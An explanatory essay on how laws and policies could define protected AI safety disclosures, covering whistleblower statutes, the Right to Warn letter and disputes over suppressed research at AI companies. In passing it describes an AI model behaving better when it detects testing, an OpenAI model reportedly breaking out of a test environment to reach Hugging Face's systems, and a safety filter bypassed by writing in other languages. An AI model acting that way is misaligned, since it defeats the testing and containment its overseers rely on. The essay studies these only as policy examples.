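# Which AI research findings would count as protected safety disclosures

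## What a publication right is and why it needs a definition

A publication right is a researcher's enforceable freedom to make a finding public without the employer's consent. The idea is part of a debate about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Researchers at these companies study how the models could cause harm and how well the safeguards work, and the companies decide which results become public. A publication right would take that decision away from the company for safety findings.

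A safety finding is a result about how an AI system could cause harm, or about how well a safeguard prevents it. A capability finding is a result about what a system can do, or about how to make it do more. If a researcher discovers that her company's chatbot filter, installed to block questions about nerve agents, lets them through when the user writes in Welsh, she has a safety finding on almost any reading. If a colleague works out how to train the same chatbot with half the computing power, he has a capability finding. Many results are harder to classify, and whether a researcher may publish those depends on the wording of the definition.

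### How research leaves an AI company

The company normally owns the paper before anyone outside has read it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Work Made for Hire* explains that under US law, a text an employee writes as part of the job is a "work made for hire", and the employer counts as its author. The employer also owns the copyright unless a written agreement provides otherwise, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright Interests Work Made for Hire by Employee*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states. Copyright covers the wording and not the facts, so it would not stop the researcher from describing the Welsh loophole again in new words, although her contract probably would.

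Some terms of one such contract became public in August 2025, when xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying files before he left for OpenAI. The case does not concern safety research, but xAI's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the confidentiality agreement that the company requires of each employee. The agreement defines confidential information to include ideas, data, know-how, discoveries and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. An employee may not disclose, use or publish any of it, during the job or afterwards, unless the work requires it or an officer of the company expressly authorises it. Employees also agree that a breach causes irreparable injury and that xAI may ask a court for an order against them without posting a bond. This is one company's account of its own contract, and other companies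 may word theirs differently. Under xAI's wording, the Welsh result would be confidential both because it is data and because a competitor could use it to the company's disadvantage.

Trade secrets are a narrower category. Under the federal definition xAI relied on, a trade secret is, in substance, information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An owner can sue under that federal law as well as under the contract. But xAI claimed that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), training data, tuning methods and system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything). A company that is suing has good reason to claim broadly, but if a court accepted the whole claim, it would be hard to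 write a useful paper about Grok that contained no trade secrets.

Permission to publish comes through prepublication review, in which a company or agency checks a text before its author may release it. The reviewers may clear the draft, ask for cuts, delay it or refuse it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous information and proposed a procedure for AI companies. The procedure includes a board of people from the safety and security teams, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before any decision to publish, and a private, time-stamped store for findings. They also point out that a company can release a result to the public, to safety researchers or to a few named people, and can choose which details to release and when. These are recommendations and do not describe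 how any particular company reviews its papers.

Reviewers may refuse publication because a paper could help a competitor, help someone carry out a mass poisoning, or just embarrass the company a week before a launch. Commercial interest can also favour publication, since Wasil and colleagues note that papers attract investors and recruits. A publication right would remove the company's veto over safety findings and leave the review of most papers unchanged, so someone would have to be able to tell which findings are safety findings.

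### Reporting, publishing and a duty to publish

A publication right is easily confused with legal protection for people who report to an authority, and with a duty on the company itself to publish.

A protected disclosure is a communication that the law or a contract shields from retaliation or legal action. The most familiar kind is a report to an authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, for example, a person is immune from trade-secret liability for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from an employee who never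 got the notice. The immunity does not cover posting the secret on a website. It may not even protect the researcher who tells an official about the Welsh loophole, since a faulty filter does not obviously break any law.

Legislators have tried to close that last gap by protecting reports of serious danger as well as of lawbreaking, but the range of people to whom a protected report can be made is still small. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover reports of danger to government officials or inside the company, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

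Company policy can draw the same line. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report a concern to an outside authority without telling the company first, and the company promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. But the policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as an example of misconduct. In July 2024, however, whistleblowers alleged in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before disclosing information to federal regulators, ThePrint reported. There has been no public finding on that allegation.

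European law goes somewhat further. OpenAI's appendix for staff in the European Union summarises when whistleblower law there may protect a public disclosure. It may do so, for example, when someone has reported a problem and no appropriate action followed within the legal time limit, when they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or when they reasonably fear that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that evidence would disappear. Outside such cases, a public disclosure may not be protected. So under the European rule, publication is mostly a fallback for when reporting has failed or would be useless.

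Under a full publication right, the researcher addresses everyone at once, including competitors and criminals, and no official reads the text first. This makes the definition much more important. OpenAI defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that its products could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include misleading outputs and "emerging risk from new model capabilities." The definition can be this broad because a concern raised internally under the policy leads to a review by the compliance team and perhaps a hearing before senior management. If the same definition determined what researchers could post online, they could publish a large share of the company's research.

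A duty to publish rests on the company. It might have to issue a summary of its safety tests with every new model, say, whether or not any employee wants it to. The company writes the summary and chooses the emphasis, so a researcher who thinks that it buried her result gets nothing from the duty. A publication right has the opposite weakness. It brings nothing to light unless some individual is willing to put her name to a paper that her employer dislikes. In June 2024 a group of AI company employees complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none at all to share it with civil society. They made the complaint in an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). (California's governor signed a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act the following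 year.)

### The Right to Warn letter

The letter followed a scandal over the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign. These agreements bar criticism of the company even when it relies only on public facts, and staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused. His shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo was still not free to publish what he knew, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined remained in force.

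On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published the letter. TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI staff, two came from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account while government oversight is lacking, but that confidentiality agreements silence them. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

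The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
2. to set up an anonymous channel through which staff can take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected";
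4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They qualified the last of these by saying that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try an adequate anonymous channel first once one exists. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to go to the public.

The scope of this scheme depends on the term "risk-related", which the signatories did not define. The nearest thing to a definition is the list of dangers near the top of the letter, which runs from the entrenchment of existing inequalities, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control over autonomous systems that might end in human extinction. By that list, a study of whether a chatbot gives worse job advice to women is risk-related, and so is nearly anything else a frontier developer might investigate.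 The vagueness did little harm to the letter's immediate purpose, which was to let people criticise their employers, because a concern can be an opinion, which people can usually express without sharing data. But a finding comes with methods, measurements and examples, which a confidentiality agreement covers.

The concession on trade secrets is just as undefined. The signatories did not say what protection would be appropriate, or whether the "confidential information" of the fourth principle could include a trade secret. If the third principle is read with xAI's view of its own secrets, researchers may speak in public only in generalities. If "appropriately" means only that a researcher should leave out details she does not need, she may say much more. OpenAI has since settled the matter for its own staff. When it published its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it distinguishes between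 raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. This distinction is hard to apply. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they replied that it had fired them for putting safety first, as reported in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

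### Two kinds of error

A definition can mistakenly protect something that is not a safety finding. For example, under a rule that protects any result "relevant to the safety of advanced AI", a researcher could publish a recipe for training models at half the usual cost by adding a page arguing that cheaper training leaves more money for safety tests. Even if that argument is right, the publication would give every competitor a valuable capability finding.

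A definition can also exclude a real safety finding. A narrower rule might protect only evidence that a model could help to kill large numbers of people. Suppose a researcher finds that her company's model behaves better whenever it can tell that someone is testing it. The rule wouldn't protect her because her paper doesn't involve deaths or weapons, even though the result casts doubt on every reassuring test the company has run.

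A definition that is too loose does a different kind of harm from one that is too narrow. Wasil and colleagues observe that a company can always release later what it holds back today, whereas nobody can recall what is already out. That is a reason to worry more about a loose definition, at least where the material is dangerous. But a narrow definition can delay warnings, and a warning about a model that millions of people already use loses much of its value if it arrives a year late. A vague definition may work like a narrow one even if it looks generous, because a researcher who cannot tell whether it covers her will often keep quiet. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement can deter people even when the suit might fail.

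A drafter has to settle five matters to keep both errors small, and the paper on the Welsh loophole raises all of them. The first is which harms to cover. Nerve agents clearly belong, but the drafter also has to decide about fraud and starvation diets, since the same loophole might let through requests for help with those. The second is where to draw the line between safety and capability. To show that the loophole matters, the researcher has to report how much information about nerve agents the chatbot can provide once the filter is bypassed. That part of her work is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help build a weapon, so its result is a finding about capability.

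Company secrets need their own rule, because an explanation of why the filter fails in Welsh may reveal how the company built it. The exact questions that got through also need one, because few people would want them published. Such content makes hers a mixed paper, one that contains both a safety finding and material that there is a recognised reason to withhold. The obvious remedy is severance, which means publishing the protected part of a document and withholding the rest, but sometimes the published part has too little detail for anyone to check.

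Finally, the drafter must name an adjudicator, the person or body with the final say on whether a researcher may publish a disputed finding. It could be the company, a court, a regulator or an outside panel. The adjudicator will need time to decide, so the drafter must also choose a default rule for what happens to a disputed paper in the meantime. Delaying the Welsh paper could leave the public unaware for months that the filter fails, but publishing it at once would show anyone who wants to ask about nerve agents which language to use before the company has fixed the filter.

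## How whistleblower laws for AI define a protected disclosure

Legislators have already had to decide which warnings from inside an AI company deserve protection, and a publication right could borrow their definitions. The relevant texts are a California statute, a US Senate bill, one section of a draft House bill, and a European directive. They differ on what a disclosure may be about, how serious the danger must be, who may receive the disclosure, and what the person making it must believe.

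### Where the four texts stand

Only the Californian and European texts are law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have done so by late January 2026.

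The 2019 EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, public health and data protection. Since August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a bill. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The original bill was still pending in early November, according to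 Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). At the start of December lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the defence bill. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

The House text is section 113 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they have since split the draft into separate bills, and that its safety rules for the largest models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking that bill at the end of November and might go ahead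 without Obernolte. Section 113 is therefore more useful as an example of wording than as a guide to what will become law.

### What the disclosure may be about

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, as does the European directive. It covers breaches, meaning acts or omissions that are unlawful or that defeat the object or purpose of the relevant EU rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A researcher who discovers that her company skipped an evaluation can report a breach. If the company did everything the Act requires and the model still worries her, she would have to argue that the company's conduct defeats the purpose of the rules, which is much harder.

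The United States has far less AI law for a company to break. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that a new model, once someone bypasses its restrictions, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could evade, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. Writing before California passed SB 53, they thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal. An employee fired for reporting the results to a government agency might therefore have had no remedy.

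The U.S. Senate bill defines two kinds of problem that a protected disclosure can report. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure breaks no law. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means.

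Section 113 of the House draft also protects reports of an "AI violation", but it limits the term to violations of federal law and omits the separate term for security lapses, even though Obernolte had introduced the House companion to Grassley's bill a year earlier. The danger clause may survive through a cross-reference, because section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal civil servants. One of those paragraphs covers evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it applies to disclosures by government employees and applicants for government jobs, so a court might hold that an engineer at a private company cannot make a disclosure "under" it. A court might instead protect the engineer, reasoning that the drafters must have meant the reference to have some effect.

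The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and Trahan's office told Saxena that this would include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A federal definition that covers only lawbreaking could then displace California's broader one. The version Trahan was reworking in November would override only state laws that are less strict.

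SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, protects reports of two kinds. An employee can report that the company has violated the Act, for example by failing to disclose an incident or by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. She can also report a danger that violates nothing, provided that it results from a "catastrophic risk". That term covers only three kinds of event:

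- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that this list excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. A disclosure about the model in Bullock and Arnold's story would count if the concern was that it might attack a power grid unprompted, but not if the concern was that criminals would tell it to. The company's false account of its tests might now be a violation itself, but only if the account concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own safety framework.

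All four texts protect only disclosures that reveal a danger or a breach. Safety findings can also include evidence that a safeguard works, or a better method of measuring whether it does, and these would not be protected. If a filter failed one test and passed nine, a publication right based on any of these definitions would let a researcher publish the failure but leave the company free to withhold the nine passes. The company would usually be glad to publish those, but it might not want to if they showed that it had chosen not to install a cheap safeguard that works.

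### How serious the danger must be

SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, arising "from a single incident". The definition excludes falls in share value and risks from information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

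The Institute for Law & AI objects that nobody can do this arithmetic reliably for a new kind of risk, and that the uncertainty will deter people from reporting. The wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report to the government, whereas whistleblower law in New York covers significant harm to a single person. The single-incident condition also excludes harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot's bad advice about drug doses killed two hundred people over a year, one household at a time, the toll would be nearly four times the threshold, but the danger clause would probably still not apply.

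The Senate bill sets no numerical threshold for harm. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal civil servants, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The federal appeals court that hears most such cases considers how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. It set out those factors in 2010 in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep federal parks and parkways safe. The board that reviews such dismissals later ordered her reinstatement, though the danger she described was far less severe than 50 casualties in one incident.

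Sayidali and colleagues discuss a real event in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that if an employee had foreseen the risk and reported it to a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her. Evading control is one of the three kinds of event SB 53 covers, but she would also have needed reason to expect casualties or damage on the scale the statute requires. Under the Senate bill, she would have had to show only that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had not dealt with it properly.

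The Senate bill sets a very low threshold for reporting security lapses. A lapse qualifies if it "could potentially allow" a theft, so an unlocked server room would count even if nobody had ever tried to get in. This threshold makes sense only because the report goes to a small audience, such as the FBI. Applying it to publication would be counterproductive, because the researcher would be alerting potential thieves to the lapse before it was fixed.

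### Who may speak, and to whom

SB 53's danger clause protects only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists only a few such incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the theft of model weights. Because the list includes theft of weights, a broad reading of the definition covers everyone who works on information security. A strict reading might cover only part of the safety team, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but they cannot use the danger clause.

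Early drafts of California's law were wider, covering contractors and any employee, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the later changes. That removal was significant because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and look for weaknesses. The Senate bill and the House draft both cover contractors and former staff. The European directive also covers shareholders, volunteers and job applicants.

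All three American texts cover disclosures only to officials and people inside the company, not to journalists, academics or the public. Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager above her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority", and the phrase may not include members of Congress. The two federal texts name Congress, along with regulators, law enforcement agencies and the US attorney general.

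Only the European directive protects public disclosures. Its Article 15 sets the conditions that OpenAI's policy summarises for its European staff. A person who reports to an authority must give it three months to act, or six in duly justified cases, before going public. She may go public at once if there are certain dangers, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or if an authority seems to be colluding with the company. In every case the disclosure must concern a breach of the rules, whereas an American employee would be able to disclose a danger that breaks no law, though only to officials and within the company.

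### Reasonable belief

None of the four texts requires the whistleblower to be right. SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" her information reveals a danger or a violation. The two federal texts cover conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The directive requires reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it. Each test is whether someone with her knowledge could sensibly have reached the same conclusion from the facts she had at the time.

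The Senate bill's text requires more than good faith, although Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes good faith as sufficient. SB 53 requires only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel that the largest developers must set up, but its section on protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes her, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

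The reasonable belief standard makes loose phrases like "substantial and specific danger" usable. Two competent researchers may disagree about whether a flaw is a substantial danger. If both have sensible grounds, the law can protect a report from the one who thinks it is, without a court having to say exactly where "substantial" begins. The employee does not need to predict how a judge would classify her finding, as long as her own reading is defensible.

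Protecting mistaken reports does little damage. If an employee reasonably but wrongly takes an ordinary engineering problem for a catastrophic risk, an official spends a few hours on the report, finds nothing in it and files it away. In California, reports from covered employees are exempt from the public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before passing one on to another part of government. The attorney general's annual report on the disclosures must be anonymised and aggregated.

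Suppose an employee posts a document online believing it shows a danger, but it contains only a detailed account of how her company trains its models. A year or two later, a court might find that her belief was reasonable and order the company to give her back her job, but it could not undo the disclosure to competitors. If she had instead reported the document to an official, almost the only question would be whether the company may punish her, and her state of mind is a fair basis for deciding that. Publication also raises the question of whether the text should be public at all, and her belief doesn't help answer it because it doesn't change what others can do with the text.

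Under the Senate bill, an employee who suffers retaliation files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If there is no final decision within 180 days, the employee may sue her employer in federal court and request a jury trial. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages. The first ruling on whether her disclosure qualified for protection therefore comes after she has made it, and probably after she has lost her job. If her report was confidential, this delay harms only her.

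The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring a second belief. The speaker escapes liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if she also had reasonable grounds to think that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. That should discourage her from attaching the whole training manual, but it is still a test of what she thought, applied after the disclosure. A publication right cannot rely on reasonable belief as heavily as these laws do, so its definition has to be more exact.

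### A filter that fails in 8 per cent of trials

Suppose the researcher who found the Welsh loophole then tests the nerve-agent filter in twenty languages, and it fails in 8 per cent of trials (an invented figure). The company shelves the study, and nobody has broken any law.

If attempts are independent, an 8 per cent success rate per attempt gives someone who tries ten times a 57 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The risk is smaller if the company suspends an account after three blocked requests. This rate alone does not show how dangerous the flaw is, and each of the four texts also requires her to show something else.

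The researcher is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53, and the statute's list of risks includes chemical weapons. But her study measures how often a filter fails, and the statute requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She also needs evidence that the model's answers amount to expert-level help, that they go beyond what a library would provide, and that somebody could act on them. If a colleague's dangerous-capability evaluation has shown this, she has a good case for going to the attorney general. If the filter were meant to block requests for phishing emails instead, the same 8 per cent failure rate would not qualify, because a human fraudster would be directing the model.

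The Senate bill sets a lower threshold for the scale of the harm, and a measured failure rate in named languages makes the danger about as specific as it can be. But the bill also requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, and on the day she finishes the study, the company has not had time to respond. If it then schedules a new version of the filter for the spring, its lawyers will call that an appropriate response, and she will have to argue that spring is too late.

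Because no law was broken, under section 113 of the House draft she can rely only on the uncertain cross-reference to the civil service rules. Another part of the draft might help her, because it defines a "critical safety incident" to include "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", with no minimum harm. If the final law required companies to report such incidents and her company kept quiet about the filter, its silence might violate federal law. The company would answer that every filter lets something through and that a known error rate is not an incident.

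The European directive does not protect her if she knows there is no breach. If she reasonably but mistakenly believes that the AI Act obliges the company to fix the filter, she may report that to an authority. She may publish only if she also meets one of the Article 15 conditions. A nerve-agent filter that fails 8 per cent of the time could plausibly meet the condition of an imminent danger to the public interest, but publishing the details could make the danger more imminent.

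### The proposed amendments

In July 2026 AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published suggestions for improving the Senate bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue for deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond". They have found no similar wording in federal whistleblower law, and they think courts would need years to settle what an appropriate response is. Meanwhile an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. Without those words, the researcher in the example could report the 8 per cent figure as soon as she had it.

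Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosures about violations of state AI laws, since the states have moved faster than Congress. They would extend protection to people who have access to a company's unreleased models under a written agreement. This is meant to cover staff of outside evaluation organisations, who don't work for the company but may see it report test results selectively. Another amendment would forbid employers to impose confidentiality agreements that could discourage a protected disclosure. The bill already stops companies from enforcing such agreements against a protected disclosure, but not from asking staff to sign them.

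The most far-reaching proposal by Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosure to the public on much the same conditions as in Europe. Employees would be protected if an earlier report had failed, or if they reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or risky, or that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health. Gitau and colleagues present this as a substitute for heavier regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely if their staff could alert the public when something went wrong. They call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented for employees in the United States, which is too strong because Chambers took her warning to a newspaper. However, she was a public servant, and the federal bills for AI workers include no similar provision.

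The combination would be broader than anything in the four texts, because it would join the American danger clause, which requires no breach, to the European freedom to address the public. It comes close to a right to publish alarming findings. Gitau and colleagues exclude only classified information, and their conditions cover when the researcher may speak, not how much detail she may include. She could therefore publish the list of languages in which the nerve-agent filter fails, with the successful prompts, if she reasonably believed the danger to be serious and imminent.

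### Breaches of a company's own safety policy

Luskin proposes a different extension, to cover reports that a company has failed to follow its own internal safety and security protocols. She argues that this would have protected many of the concerns that AI employees have taken to the press, such as complaints in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model. The advantage for a drafter is that the employee only has to compare the company's own written standard with what happened, and nobody has to estimate casualties or decide what "substantial" means.

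SB 53 already protects some reports that a developer broke its own safety protocols. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and failure to follow it can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Because such a failure violates the law, the general whistleblower statute protects an employee who reports it, whether or not she is a covered employee. If a developer promised in its framework that no more than 5 per cent of nerve-agent requests would get past the filter, a study that found 8 per cent would be evidence of a violation, regardless of how many casualties were likely. Luskin's version would also cover protocols the company has never published and risks well short of catastrophe.

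The weakness of this standard is that the company controls it. The company can promise "robust safeguards" instead of a specific figure such as 5 per cent. It can also change an inconvenient promise, since SB 53 allows material changes to the framework as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law that punished only broken promises would favour the developer with the vaguest policy. It would also leave some of the most useful research unprotected. For example, a researcher who finds that her company's model behaves better during tests would have no breach to report if the company had followed its testing protocol.

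## Safety findings and findings about a company's products

A finding that a chatbot gives out nerve-agent recipes is clearly a safety finding. It is less clear whether "safety" covers a finding that the chatbot recommends starvation diets, or that it will put thousands of junior accountants out of work. Such findings are also about a product, and the company that sells it has commercial reasons to withhold them.

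### Three scopes of harm

The narrowest scope covers only catastrophic harm, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. SB 53's danger clause, which sets a high threshold for casualties and damage, is roughly this narrow.

A middle scope also covers any physical or psychological injury to users. It would include the starvation diets and a chatbot that encourages a lonely man's delusions. Read literally, it leaves out harm to a woman whose former husband uses a chatbot to work out where she has moved, because she is not the user. A drafter could include her by writing "people" instead of "users".

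The widest scope adds any serious effect on society, such as job losses, discrimination, pollution or damage to elections. Only a scope about this wide would cover all the dangers the Right to Warn signatories list, the first of which is the entrenchment of existing inequalities.

Whichever scope a drafter picks, the rule should define it by the subject of the research, not the result. Suppose one economist finds that a model will eliminate a tenth of accounting jobs and another finds that it will eliminate none. If the rule protects only findings of a serious effect, only the first economist may publish, and the public gets a distorted picture. A rule that protects research on whether AI causes serious job losses would cover both findings.

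### Four disputes over company research

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left the company in September 2025. In December, Wired, citing four unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing evidence that AI could harm the economy, and that at least two members of the team had quit (cited in Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between serious research and work as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). The team's head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political damage-control specialist (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

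In April 2026, Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, that Lehane had killed or sidelined five lines of research. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, lists them as the environmental impact of AI, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between urban and rural areas, how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts.

OpenAI's managers defended a policy without admitting to censorship. Shortly after Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also "build solutions", because it releases the technology and people expect it to take responsibility for the outcome. Lehane told Sun that he wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". In a Financial Times interview reported in *OpenAI tvrdi*, on the Croatian news site tportal, Chatterji responded to a more general charge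 of selective research. He said that his economists were getting better data and could now study what actually happens instead of relying on theory.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the shelved studies found, or how many produced any findings. The company has also published at least one commercially unfavourable result. In August 2026 it reported that customers' revenue per employee had no meaningful association with how heavily their staff used ChatGPT. This appeared in a small table on page 35, according to *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026). The result is weak evidence about the product's value, since the revenue figures date from before the employees began using it. In June OpenAI had also announced the Economic Research Exchange, a programme to support outside economists (Republic World, *OpenAI Wants Economists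 to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*). Neither step disproves the account given by Cunningham and the unnamed sources, but both are evidence against the idea that the company suppresses every unfavourable finding.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed stricter vetting of research papers, relying on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals among the new rules. Researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI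 research for competitive advantage*.

DeepMind told the Financial Times that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely released them after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem. The scientists' account conflicts with this reply on at least one paper, about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. The newspaper's source said DeepMind had stopped that paper because it might look like a hostile act against a rival. Without the paper, an outsider cannot tell whether the vulnerabilities endangered anyone or only made the chatbot give silly answers.

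Google had been through a more public dispute in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the risks of ever larger language models. They drew mostly on existing research to argue that training such models uses a great deal of energy, that the training text is too large to check and contains the web's prejudices, and that readers mistake fluent output for understanding. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

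Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She asked them to explain the review and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her co-authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice.

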